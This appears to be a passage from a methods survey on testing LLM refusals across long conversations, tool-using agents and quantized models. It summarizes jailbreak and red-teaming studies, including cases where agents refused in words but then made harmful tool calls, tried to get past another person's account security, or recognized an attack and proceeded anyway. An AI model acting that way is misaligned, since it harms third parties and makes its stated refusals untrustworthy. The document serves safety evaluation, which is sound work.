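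| Full conversation | All 40 messages in one chat |

Comparing the single attempt with the last reply in the friendly-history arm measures the effect of conversation history that contains no pressure. The other three arms should all be scored on whether any of the 40 replies was unsafe. If the model fails no more often in the full conversation than in the reworded attempts, repeated chances probably explain most of the multi-turn effect. If it fails much more often, the history or the gradual emergence of intent contributes. Rewriting a message to stand alone can make its aim more obvious, so researchers should check that the rewrites ask for the same thing as the originals.

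*Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows the value of this control in another field. A small model did about as well on reasoning tasks with eight independent attempts as with eight turns of feedback, so its earlier wrong answers added little.

The user's messages can come from a fixed script or from a simulated user, usually another language model. A fixed script allows matched comparisons because every configuration gets the same messages, but later messages may not fit the model's replies. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) used a compromise in 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots. Its protocol was fixed, but the simulated user declined help again only if the chatbot had just recommended it. Flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent in recommending outside help.

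Another option is to use a fixed conversation history, including the assistant's replies. OpenAI describes its offline tests for GPT-5.1 as typically very long conversations seeded with undesired behavior from past models. This is a useful test of whether a model recovers from a bad history, but it doesn't test whether the model would have produced that history itself.

Simulated users can react naturally, but they introduce another source of variation. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, changing the tested model also changed the simulated user. A better design uses the same simulator for every model and runs both kinds of test. In the independent attempts, the simulator can be given the earlier replies while the tested model starts fresh each time. The simulator then has the same chance to adapt to refusals in both tests, so any remaining difference is more likely to come from the history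 given to the tested model.

The evaluator should score every reply and record when the first unsafe one appears. The failure rate at turn $t$ is then

$$h_t=\frac{\text{conversations with their first unsafe reply at turn }t}{\text{conversations with no unsafe reply before turn }t}$$

If turns were only repeated attempts, $h_t$ would stay flat or fall, because the model would answer the requests it is most likely to answer early on. A rising $h_t$ under repeated requests suggests that the conversation is weakening refusals. With gradual escalation, $h_t$ could also rise because the early messages weren't harmful. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) counts a conversation as a non-violation if no breach occurs within 20 turns, which doesn't establish what would happen at turn 40. After a first failure, the evaluator should keep scoring to learn whether the model returns to refusing.

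Scoring every turn gives a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. At the 2.3% false-alarm rate that Timm and colleagues measured for their judge, a conversation with 40 safe replies would have a 61% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. People should therefore review the first flagged reply in each conversation. Human labels need checking too. When *DistressBench* asked clinicians to label individual turns, their agreement was barely better than chance ($\kappa \approx 0.03$, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.64 for the final turn, and the researchers withdrew the turn-by-turn analysis. Defining an unsafe reply clearly and testing the definition on a small sample first might prevent such disagreement.

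Each arm also needs a benign version with the same number of turns. The evaluator can separate the effect of the number of turns from that of the amount of text by putting the friendly history into a single message as a transcript, followed by the harmful request.

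## Testing refusal when the model has tools

Some models with tools refuse a harmful request in words while carrying it out. The evaluator therefore has to record both what the model writes and which tools it calls.

### Early evidence from 2024

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 harmful tasks in areas such as fraud and harassment. Each task has a benign counterpart and requires two to eight simulated tools that return fixed results. When asked directly, Mistral Large 2 refused 1% of the harmful tasks, GPT-4o 49% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85%.

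The researchers also wrote tool-free chat versions of many tasks. All four models refused more often in chat. GPT-4o refused 73% of requests in chat and 50% as an agent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%. The researchers report comparing 76 tasks, but every published rate is a multiple of 1/44, which suggests 44 requests per model. If so, the gap for Claude was only three requests. The agreement among the four models is better evidence than any one of the smaller gaps.

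AgentHarm also contains an early case of refusals that came too late or had no effect. Many services let a developer force the model to call a tool. With that setting on, Claude 3 Opus's refusal rate barely changed, from 85.2% to 84.5%, but its harm score rose from 14.4% to 29.5%. The 15.5% of runs without a refusal had an average score of 84%, which accounts for about 13 points of the new score. The other 16 or so points must come from runs that the judge marked as refusals, in which the model earned on average about a fifth of the credit for the harmful task.

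Agents that control a web browser showed a larger gap. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) paired 100 harmful chat requests with browser tasks. For example, a request to write a manipulative email became a request to write it to a particular person through a mail website. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the requests in chat and 74% in the browser. The increase was much smaller for o1-preview (4% to 13%) and Claude 3 Opus (2% to 11%).

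After people strategically rewrote the requests that the agents had refused, agents based on GPT-4o and o1-preview pursued 98 and 63 of the 100 harmful behaviors, respectively. These figures combine the effects of the browser and the rewriting, so the rise from 12% to 74% is more relevant to transfer, although the browser tasks in that comparison included details that the chat requests lacked.

Kumar and colleagues checked whether long inputs explained the gap by putting a web page of about 25,000 tokens before each chat request. Only Gemini 1.5 became more compliant, and only slightly. They also found agents that refused and then acted anyway. In one run, o1-preview was asked to get past the security question on another person's account. It wrote five refusals in a row, then clicked on the question to look for an easier one. If a scaffold keeps prompting the agent for its next action after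 a refusal, each prompt gives the agent another chance to comply, much as each turn does in a long conversation.

### Matched studies from 2026

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) compared what models said with the tool calls they made in the same run. They gave six models simulated tools in fields such as finance and education, and most of the harmful scenarios used jailbreaks. All six models sometimes made a forbidden call and then refused in the final message. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a forbidden call in 7% of the runs where it refused in words.

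Some of these runs may be less serious than they sound. The scoring used only the final message, so a model that looked up protected records and then declined to share them would count as refusing in words while acting. The lookup still broke the rules, but the user didn't get the records. The study is good evidence that words and actions can diverge. However, it had no chat condition without tools, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as having one, so it can't measure how many refusals are lost when a model gets tools.

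The benchmark's main safety score also depends heavily on how often a model uses tools. With a neutral system prompt, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21–33% for the other five models. But Claude made no calls at all in 74% of runs. Across the six models, only 11–24% of runs with at least one call had no forbidden calls. Claude may still have shown better judgment, since calling no tools can be the right response to a harmful request. The benchmark also counted most calls to a data tool as forbidden, so a run with any calls had little chance of being scored as safe.

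The score can be misleading. A system prompt that encouraged tool use raised DeepSeek V3.2's share of safe runs from 21% to 50%, apparently because the model made fewer tool calls (1.8 per run instead of 3.4). Among runs with at least one tool call, the safe share rose only from 14% to 22%.

Gupta and colleagues did compare chat with tools, using 384 matched harmful requests per model in finance, healthcare, education and law. The third column of this table is conditioned divergence. The last column, calculated from the study's overall rates, gives the unsafe-call rate for the requests that the model had not refused in chat:

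| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call if refused in chat | Unsafe call if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

The third column would be all zeros if refusals transferred perfectly, and the last two columns would be equal if a refusal in chat gave no information about the model's actions. Llama was about half as likely to make an unsafe call on a request it had refused in chat as on one it had not. For Qwen the difference was small, so its chat refusals were weak evidence of what it would do with tools. The two models had almost the same refusal rate in chat, so a chat test alone would not have revealed this difference between them.

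Most of the gap was present without adversarial pressure. Adding pressure to the tool prompts raised divergence to 66% for Qwen and 35% for Mistral, but not for the other three models.

The smallest effects come from Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, who tested 11 models that accept images. The tools could zoom in on an image, label its contents, read text in it or run code on it. Each model received the same harmful requests with and without these tools. Failures to refuse rose in every model, by 5.7 percentage points on average:

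| Model | Failures without tools | Failures with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the 4.5-point rise means a third more failures. The effect also appeared outside the researchers' own scaffold. Google's Gemini 3 Flash failed to refuse 33.1% of requests in its ordinary mode and 48.2% in Agentic Vision, a mode with built-in tools. However, the study reports no results for benign requests, so it is unclear whether the tools made models less likely to refuse in general.

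### Why the effects differ in size

| Study | Result | What changed besides the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4o's harmful attempts rose from 12% to 74% | Task details, browser content |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | GPT-4o's refusals fell from 73% to 50% | The task itself |
| *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* | Refusals fell by 15.5 to 84.4 points | Instructions, how refusals were counted |
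| Gupta and colleagues | 10–52% of requests refused in chat led to unsafe calls | Wording of the request |
| Takehi and colleagues | Failures to refuse rose by 2.3 to 12.6 points | Instructions for using tools |

Gupta and colleagues report a share of the requests refused in chat, while the other studies report changes in the rate for all requests, so the figures can't be compared directly. For Qwen, 52% of the 75% refused in chat is 39% of all requests, still much higher than any increase in the image study.

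The studies also used tools differently. In the image study, the model used them to examine a picture before answering, and the harm was in the answer. In the other studies, the tool call was often itself the harmful act, such as sending a message or changing a record. A model may refuse less often when it has to fill in the fields of a harmful tool call than when it has to write a harmful paragraph.

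The gap in refusals between chat and tool use also depends on the request. *Tool Mediation* tested eight open models on the AgentHarm tasks and measured how strongly each model's activations represented a request as harmful. The gap was largest when this signal was weaker and usually shrank when it was strongest. A benchmark of blatant requests could therefore understate the gap for subtler ones.

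*Before Retrieval Begins* gave seven open models harmful requests that came with a web address and a tool to open it. Replacing the requested action (such as explaining how to make something) with a neutral one changed how often the models opened the page by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 points for replacing the topic. An evaluator who softens the verb when rewriting a request could therefore change the models' behavior more than they expect.

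The wording of the request is the main confound in the study by Gupta and colleagues, because only the tool prompts named tools. Cartagena and Teixeira partly tested this by comparing requests that named a tool with requests that only described the goal. Naming the tool made no significant difference to safety in five of their six models, but it lowered the share of safe runs by 10 points in GPT-5.2. Naming tools probably doesn't explain a gap of 52%, but wording could still affect the comparison with chat, because tools were available with both versions of the request.

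The scaffold can matter more than any of these factors. Three studies measured how often the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused AgentHarm tasks. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it refused 94%, *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* found 10%, and Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, found 5%. The studies used different selections of tasks and counted refusals differently, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Andriushchenko and colleagues had trouble getting valid tool calls from the model, so they told it to use a custom format instead of the standard one, which may also have affected its refusals.

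Some scaffolds may not give the model a workable way to refuse. According to *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 running as agents never refused harmful tasks unless the scaffold included explicit safety reasoning and a refusal option. But GPT-4o refused about half of the AgentHarm tasks in a simpler loop. If a scaffold accepts only tool calls, a refusal rate of zero may reflect the scaffold as much as the model's training.

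### Finding the responsible part

Unlike a chat prompt, an agent's prompt usually describes the agent's role, explains how to call tools, and specifies each tool's name, purpose and arguments in a structured format such as JSON. Adding these parts one at a time can show which one weakens refusals.

*Tool Mediation* kept the text of each task the same and changed the surrounding instructions. In the third condition below, the tools were visible but the prompt told the model to answer in ordinary prose. These are the refusal rates for four of the eight models:

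| Model | Chat | Agent role, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 96% | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 73% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 97% | 64% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 94% | 85% | 78% |

The agent role had little consistent effect. Across the eight models, making the tools visible accounted for 35–88% of the total drop in refusals. However, the system prompt in that condition still instructed models to use tools where possible, which conflicted with the instruction to answer in prose. Without that conflict, visible tools accounted for 23–62% of the drop. To count refusals, the study used a judge model to label the text in chat, but used software to check for the calls that the harmful task required when models had tools. Some of the drop between the second and third conditions could therefore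 come from the change in measurement.

Pan and colleagues looked more closely at the tool specifications. They took 400 harmful requests that came with tools and had a model rewrite each one as a benign request with the same scenario and tools. Switching from a chat prompt to the full agent prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 58% to 3%.

To find the cause, the researchers measured each request along a refusal direction extracted from chat prompts. The separation score is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request measures higher along this direction than a randomly chosen benign one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

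| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Tool-use instructions added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool specifications added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Specifications rewritten as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Specifications filled with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |
| Chat lengthened to match the agent prompt | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

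In all three models, adding the tool specifications reduced separation by far the most, and added length alone reduced it much less. Rewriting the specifications as plain text recovered most or all of the lost separation, while replacing their words with nonsense but keeping the structure recovered little or none. So the format seems to matter more than what the tools do. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to treat this format as a cue to act.

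The researchers report refusal rates only for the chat prompt and the full agent prompt, so the table shows how separation changed at each step but not how behavior changed. They always added the specifications last, and the specifications might have a smaller effect without the role and instructions. The plain-text version also left out the argument types and the markers for required fields, so more than the punctuation changed.

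In a further experiment, Pan and colleagues calculated the average change in Llama's activations when the specifications went from plain text to the structured format, then subtracted that change while the model generated its response. At moderate strength, the subtraction raised refusals from 5% to 47.5% and cut harmful tool calls from 95% to 45%. At twice that strength, harmful calls fell to 2.5%, but 77.5% of the outputs were unusable. This is good evidence that the format contributes to harmful calls in Llama 3.1 8B. A matching test on benign requests would strengthen it, because pushing a model away from tool use in general could also produce refusals.

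### Why restoring the refusal signal is not enough

If tools weaken refusals by weakening an internal signal, restoring the signal should bring the refusals back. Gupta and colleagues tested this by running each request in chat, recording its position along the refusal direction, and setting the model's activations to that value when the same request came with tools. They then counted how many unsafe calls disappeared:

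| Model | Unsafe calls that disappeared | Replaced by a safe call | Replaced by no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Command-R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |

In four of the five models, most unsafe calls remained after the intervention. Gemma was the exception, but it made few unsafe calls to begin with, and almost all of its improvement came from making no call. Of the calls the five models still made, 80–96% were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to have more effect on whether a model acts than on which action it chooses.

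This result doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Pan and colleagues, because the two interventions were different. Gupta and colleagues restored one number at one layer to its chat value. Pan and colleagues subtracted the average effect of the tool format, which may include changes that the refusal direction doesn't capture, and they could adjust the strength of the subtraction. Even at the best setting, 45% of their harmful requests led to harmful calls.

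*Tool Mediation* suggests why restoring the signal would only partly fix the problem. It found that information about harm largely survived when models had tools. A harm direction learned in chat still separated harmful from benign tool prompts, with scores of 0.76 to 0.91. Pan and colleagues report similar scores, 0.74 to 0.82, but call them a degradation. The bigger change was in how the models used the information. When a chat prompt and a tool prompt registered as equally harmful, the model was more likely to refuse the chat prompt. With tools, a request had to register as much more harmful before the model refused.

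If tools raise the threshold for refusing as well as weakening the signal, restoring the signal to its value in chat would still leave many requests below the new threshold, which is roughly what Gupta and colleagues found. This explanation combines studies that used different models and requests, and nobody has tested it directly.

The restoration experiment is also a weaker test for some models than for others. In Llama 3.1 70B, tools didn't significantly lower the signal, so restoring it could hardly have helped. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the refusal direction made the models refuse more in chat, the opposite of what one would expect if the direction controlled refusal. The experiment may have failed to recover more refusals partly because the researchers restored the wrong signal.

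Together, the studies are good evidence that tool specifications weaken refusals in several open models, and that the format of the specifications is one of the causes. A weaker internal signal explains part of the drop in refusals. The rest could come from a higher threshold for refusing, the wording of the requests or mechanisms that a single direction can't capture.

The transcripts also suggest that recognizing harm doesn't always lead a model to refuse. In an exploratory analysis by Cartagena and Teixeira, Claude identified the attack in its reasoning in 222 of its 254 unsafe runs but went ahead anyway. The count is approximate because the analysis relied on keywords. In one example, Claude reasoned that the system's own access controls would decide whether the user had permission, then tried to read four passwords and keys.

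### Results on recent frontier models

Pan and colleagues' evidence that the tool format reduces refusals comes mainly from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also report that, without added safeguards, Gemini 3.1 Flash refused 40% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks and GPT-5.4-mini refused 39%. These rates are low, but they don't report a matching chat test for either model, so the rates alone don't show that either model refuses less often with tools than in chat.

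The format may not have the same effect on every frontier model. As part of a proposed safeguard, Pan and colleagues had each model judge whether a request was safe before acting. Using plain-text instead of structured specifications for that judgment raised refusals from 6% to 72% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 70.5% to 79.5% in Gemini 3.1 Flash, but lowered them from 66% to 57% in GPT-5.4-mini. A developer should test the format on its own model before putting effort into changing it.

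Takehi and colleagues provide the best matched evidence on larger frontier models. They also tried to separate the effect of the tools from that of the accompanying instructions by running five proprietary models with both a short prompt and a more structured one. Tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 percentage points with the short prompt and 4.2 with the structured one, while the structure itself changed the rate by at most half a point. The content of the tools' output also mattered little. Models failed to refuse about 34% of requests whether the zoom tool worked or just returned the original image.

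The researchers suggest that tool results weaken refusal by burying the original request. Among requests that the model had refused without tools, failures rose with the number of tool calls. But a model that decides to refuse has little reason to keep calling tools, so the extra calls could be a result of compliance rather than its cause. The researchers ran a better test by repeating the original request and image just before the final answer. This lowered the failure rate by 7.6% on average, which suggests that buried requests account for a modest part of the failures.

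The newest models in these comparisons date from spring 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. The existing results are a reason to test newer models with tools, but we can't use them to predict how large the gap will be. Even among models released within a few months of each other, the increase in the image study ranged from 2.3 to 12.6 points.

### Running the test

The most informative test adds the parts of the deployed agent in stages, using the same harmful requests each time:

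| Stage | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| 1 | The request in chat |
| 2 | The agent's role and instructions added |
| 3 | Tool specifications added as plain text |
| 4 | The same specifications in the deployed format, with an instruction to answer in prose |
| 5 | The same specifications, with permission to call the tools |
| 6 | The full scaffold, which returns results and lets the agent continue |

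A seventh condition should put the request in chat with irrelevant tools attached, such as a weather lookup. If the format alone weakens refusals, these tools should weaken them too. That would matter for ordinary chat products, where a search tool or calculator may be attached to every conversation. With 400 harmful and 400 benign requests, the seven conditions take 5,600 runs.

The request should make sense in every condition. "Transfer the money" has no clear meaning without a tool to transfer it, and a chat model may answer that it has no access to the account. *Tool Mediation* found that in chat, Gemma 4 12B mentioned only a lack of ability or access in response to 45% of the benign requests. An evaluator who counts these answers as refusals will overstate how safe the model is in chat, and therefore how much safety it loses with tools. It helps to phrase requests so that a useful written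 answer is possible, for example by asking for the text of a message as well as its delivery.

Each run then falls into one of four groups:

| | No forbidden call | Forbidden call |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses in words | A refusal | A refusal in words only |
| Doesn't refuse in words | Check the text for harm | An unsafe action |

Responses with neither a refusal nor a forbidden call need attention because a model can do harm without using a tool. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Mistral 7B opened the web page for only 8% of harmful requests, but it answered most of the others harmfully from its own knowledge, and 67% of its responses overall were harmful. A written refusal also doesn't rule out a call. Across the seven models in that study, a third of the harmful requests that led to a call also got a written refusal. Opening a page is less serious than sending money, so the evaluator should decide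 in advance which calls count as harm and which count only as preparation.

The benign requests can use the same inputs as the harmful ones. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, the models opened 95–100% of the same web pages when asked to summarize them, so inability to use the tool didn't explain why they opened them less often for harmful requests.

Finally, the evaluator should check what the scaffold does after a refusal. The log should record whether the run ended, whether the scaffold prompted the model for another action, and whether it rejected the refusal as an invalid tool call. If the deployed scaffold retries automatically, the test should do the same and count any later harmful action as a failure. The evaluator should also report the outcome at the first refusal separately, because ending the run there may be enough to fix the problem for a model that refuses once and then complies,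 but not for one that never refuses.

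## Testing refusal after quantization

Tools and long histories change what a model reads, whereas quantization changes the model itself.

### A rounding example

A four-bit number can take 16 values. A simple scheme uses 15 of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7, and stores one step size for each block of weights (the numbers that make up most of a model). The approximation of a weight $w$ is

$$Q(w) = s \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max |w|}{7}$$

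where the maximum is over the block. If the largest weight is 0.70, the step $s$ is 0.10, so 0.26 becomes 0.3 and 0.034 becomes 0. Now add one outlier of 2.8 to the block. The step widens to 0.40, 0.26 becomes 0.4, and every weight below 0.2 becomes 0.

Smaller blocks limit the damage because each outlier affects fewer neighbors. But every block needs its own step size, which takes memory. With 32 extra bits per block, a "four-bit" weight takes 4.5 bits in blocks of 64 and 5 bits in blocks of 32.

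People who download quantized open models mostly choose between GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ copies. GGUF is a file format for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. GGUF files come in many precisions, and the digit in a name such as Q4_K_M is the approximate number of bits per weight. AWQ and GPTQ are methods that usually produce four-bit weights. Both run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to decide how to round. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) explains that AWQ finds the channels (dimensions of the activations) that matter most for that text and scales them up before rounding, so that the error falls mainly on the others. GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for the errors already made.

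A server can also compress the KV cache, the keys and values that a model stores for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the input and can take up most of the memory in long conversations. An operator can run a 16-bit model with a 4-bit cache, and the model's name wouldn't show it.

### How a small error can reverse a refusal

Whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few words of its reply. Suppose there are only two possible openings, one that refuses and one that complies, and let $m$ be the margin by which the model scores the refusal higher. At temperature $\tau$, the chance of complying is

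$$\Pr(\text{comply}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of zero, called greedy decoding, the model always picks the opening with the higher score. The table shows what happens if rounding lowers the margin by 0.3:

| Margin before → after | Compliance at temperature 0 | Compliance at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 → −0.1 | 0% → 100% | 45% → 52% |
| 1.0 → 0.7 | 0% → 0% | 27% → 33% |
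| 4.0 → 3.7 | 0% → 0% | 1.8% → 2.4% |

Greedy decoding exaggerates the effect of quantization on a borderline request and hides it on a request with a margin of 1. Firm refusals hold with or without greedy decoding.

Rounding can raise margins as well as lower them, so many reversals may cancel out. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this on three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which left many requests near the borderline. The eight-bit versions predicted ordinary text about as well as the originals, yet 3–10% of requests got a different safety label. The overall rate of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, which is within the range expected by chance.

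Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found a similar pattern in tests of social bias on 50 quantized models. Up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased without changing the overall score, and uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to flip as confident ones. A few striking examples of lost refusals are therefore weak evidence of a problem, and an evaluator needs to measure the net change in refusals.

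### Good quality scores, fewer refusals

The net change can still be large. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models from four families. In nine combinations, the quality score rose or fell by less than two points while refusals of harmful requests dropped by 12 to 68 points:

| Model | Format | Change in quality score | Change in refusals (points) |
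|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine builds in the table were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. In two other builds, both of Qwen2.5 1.5B, quality and refusals collapsed together, so an ordinary quality check would catch the problem. A developer who checked only quality would probably have released the nine.

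The largest numbers warrant caution. All the models have about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the three biggest losses come from models with fewer than 3 billion. Rounding is also unlikely to make a model eight points better, so those builds may have differed from their baselines in some other way, such as the chat template. The size of the loss also depends on how one counts refusals. By a judge model's labels, the largest change in any GPTQ build was 51 points rather than 68, and no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2, which would remove that row from the table.

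Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ each lowered Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate by more than 20 points. In Kaya's test of the same model, AWQ made no significant difference, and GPTQ lowered the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests by about 5 points. Kaya built the quantized copies with different software and used jailbreak prompts rather than plain requests, and either difference could explain the disagreement. An evaluator can only test a particular build on particular requests, so the claim "AWQ is safe for Llama 3.2 3B" is too general to test.

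### Why the format's name doesn't predict the result

Kaya's main experiment asked whether refusals change because of the size of the rounding error or its exact pattern. Ordinary four-bit rounding had shifted two of the three models, in opposite directions. Qwen2.5 3B was more likely to continue a compliant reply that the test had started for it, while Llama 3.2 3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts. Kaya then made copies with random errors of the same size, and copies with the actual rounding error reversed, so that every weight that had gone up went down by the same amount:

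| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5 3B, harmful continuations | Llama 3.2 3B, compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rounding error | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Random errors, average of six copies | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Rounding error reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |

The random errors had little effect on average, and reversing the real error appeared to reverse the shift. Neither reversed copy alone differed significantly from the original, but both clearly differed from the copies with the real error. So the pattern of the error matters, and that pattern depends on the model, the rounding method and the block size.

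It is hard to find a shortcut for testing refusal after quantization. Applying only half the rounding error to Llama 3.2 3B cut compliance by 5.8 points, while the model's predictions of ordinary text barely changed. The number of bits per weight doesn't predict the result either. A build of Qwen2.5 3B at 5 bits shifted by 4 points, whereas one at 4.25 bits didn't shift.

Examining the model's internals hasn't helped much in testing refusal. Kadadekar found the refusal direction almost unchanged in every AWQ and GPTQ build, including those that lost the most refusals. Kaya found builds in which activations moved along that direction but behavior stayed the same.

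The drop in Llama's compliance wasn't a safety improvement, because the four-bit build's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on benign requests written like jailbreaks. The size of Qwen's shift is uncertain. It was 6 points by the judge model's labels but 19 by Kaya's own, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33, mainly because the judge model missed harm in replies that the test had cut short.

### When the model is simply broken

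Severe quantization can make a model's output incoherent. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, distinguishes accumulated imprecision, which leaves the model's computations recognizable, from a collapse of those computations. Two-bit models usually collapse in this way, but four-bit models usually don't.

Safety tests can count incoherent responses as compliance. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, reported that Qwen3 1.7B's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 57% to 78% after simple four-bit rounding. But 42% of the four-bit model's responses were repetitive and incoherent, compared with 3% before. When someone asked for an insult, for example, it repeated variations on the word "insinuating". The larger Qwen3 4B remained coherent, and its compliance rose only from 14.7% to 19.0%, or 13 more requests out of 300. With AWQ,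 another quantization method, its compliance fell from 14.7% to 11.0%.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) gives an even clearer example. One eight-bit method was incompatible with Gemma 7B and made it produce nonsense, which two automated classifiers scored as a 100% attack success rate. The researchers noticed the problem and excluded that version of the model, but a pipeline that reports only the final score would have reported the 100%.

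### Losses in other languages, and repairs to the weights

Al Hakim and colleagues also tested harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. The table gives the share of safe responses for two of their three models, including a repair described below:

| Model | Build | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 83% | 15% | 32% |
| | GPTQ | 79% | 7% | 15% |
| | AWQ | 81% | 10% | 25% |
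| | AWQ with protected weights | 90% | 66% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 87% | 81% | 81% |
| | GPTQ | 87% | 74% | 72% |
| | AWQ | 88% | 80% | 78% |
| | AWQ with protected weights | 89% | 90% | 89% |

With GPTQ, Qwen's safe responses fell by 7 points in Korean and 9 in Arabic, but testing only in English would have shown no problem. Rounding may hurt most where refusals were already uncertain, which could explain part of the drop but not all of it, because Qwen was nearly as safe in Korean and Arabic as in English before quantization. Some of Llama's loss with GPTQ may be general damage to the model, since the same build also fell from 77% to 35% on a multiple-choice safety test. The language test also has a separate category for nonsense, so fewer safe responses don't necessarily mean more harmful ones.

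The repair keeps the most safety-relevant weights at 16 bits. To find them, the researchers measured how strongly each weight affected the model's performance on 128 safety examples, subtracted its effect on ordinary text, and added a similar score for fairness. This is a form of safety-aware calibration, whereas calibrating on ordinary text alone does not specifically protect refusals.

The repaired Llama build was 57 points safer in Arabic than the original model. Keeping some of the original weights can't explain a gain this large over the original, so the repair must have done more than restore lost refusals. One possibility is that it made the model over-refuse, which the safety tests didn't measure.

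The repair also gives up most of the memory savings. The main version keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits and stores the other 40% at four:

$$0.6 \times 16 + 0.4 \times 4 = 11.2 \text{ bits per weight}$$

An ordinary eight-bit build is smaller than that, and in this study the eight-bit formats stayed close to the originals, apart from the broken Gemma build. Protecting only 20% of the weights brings the average down to 6.4 bits, which is smaller than eight-bit. In Llama, that version still cut harmful responses on one English test from 6.1% to 4.8%, but its score on the multiple-choice test fell by almost 3 points.

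Other repairs change how the model is rounded or retrain it afterwards. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced Q-resafe, which patches an already quantized model, in *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-Aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models*. They report that it restores safety to the original model's level with little loss of usefulness. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) object in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety* that Q-resafe needs an additional dataset and keeps some weights at higher precision.

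Their alternative adjusts the model before rounding so that the result stays close to the safety-trained model and away from the pretrained one. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}(p_{\text{tuned}} \,\|\, p_{\text{quantized}}) - \alpha\, \text{KL}(p_{\text{pretrained}} \,\|\, p_{\text{quantized}})$$

where KL measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push away from the pretrained model. It needs no safety data, only 128 samples of ordinary text, but it does need the pretrained model.

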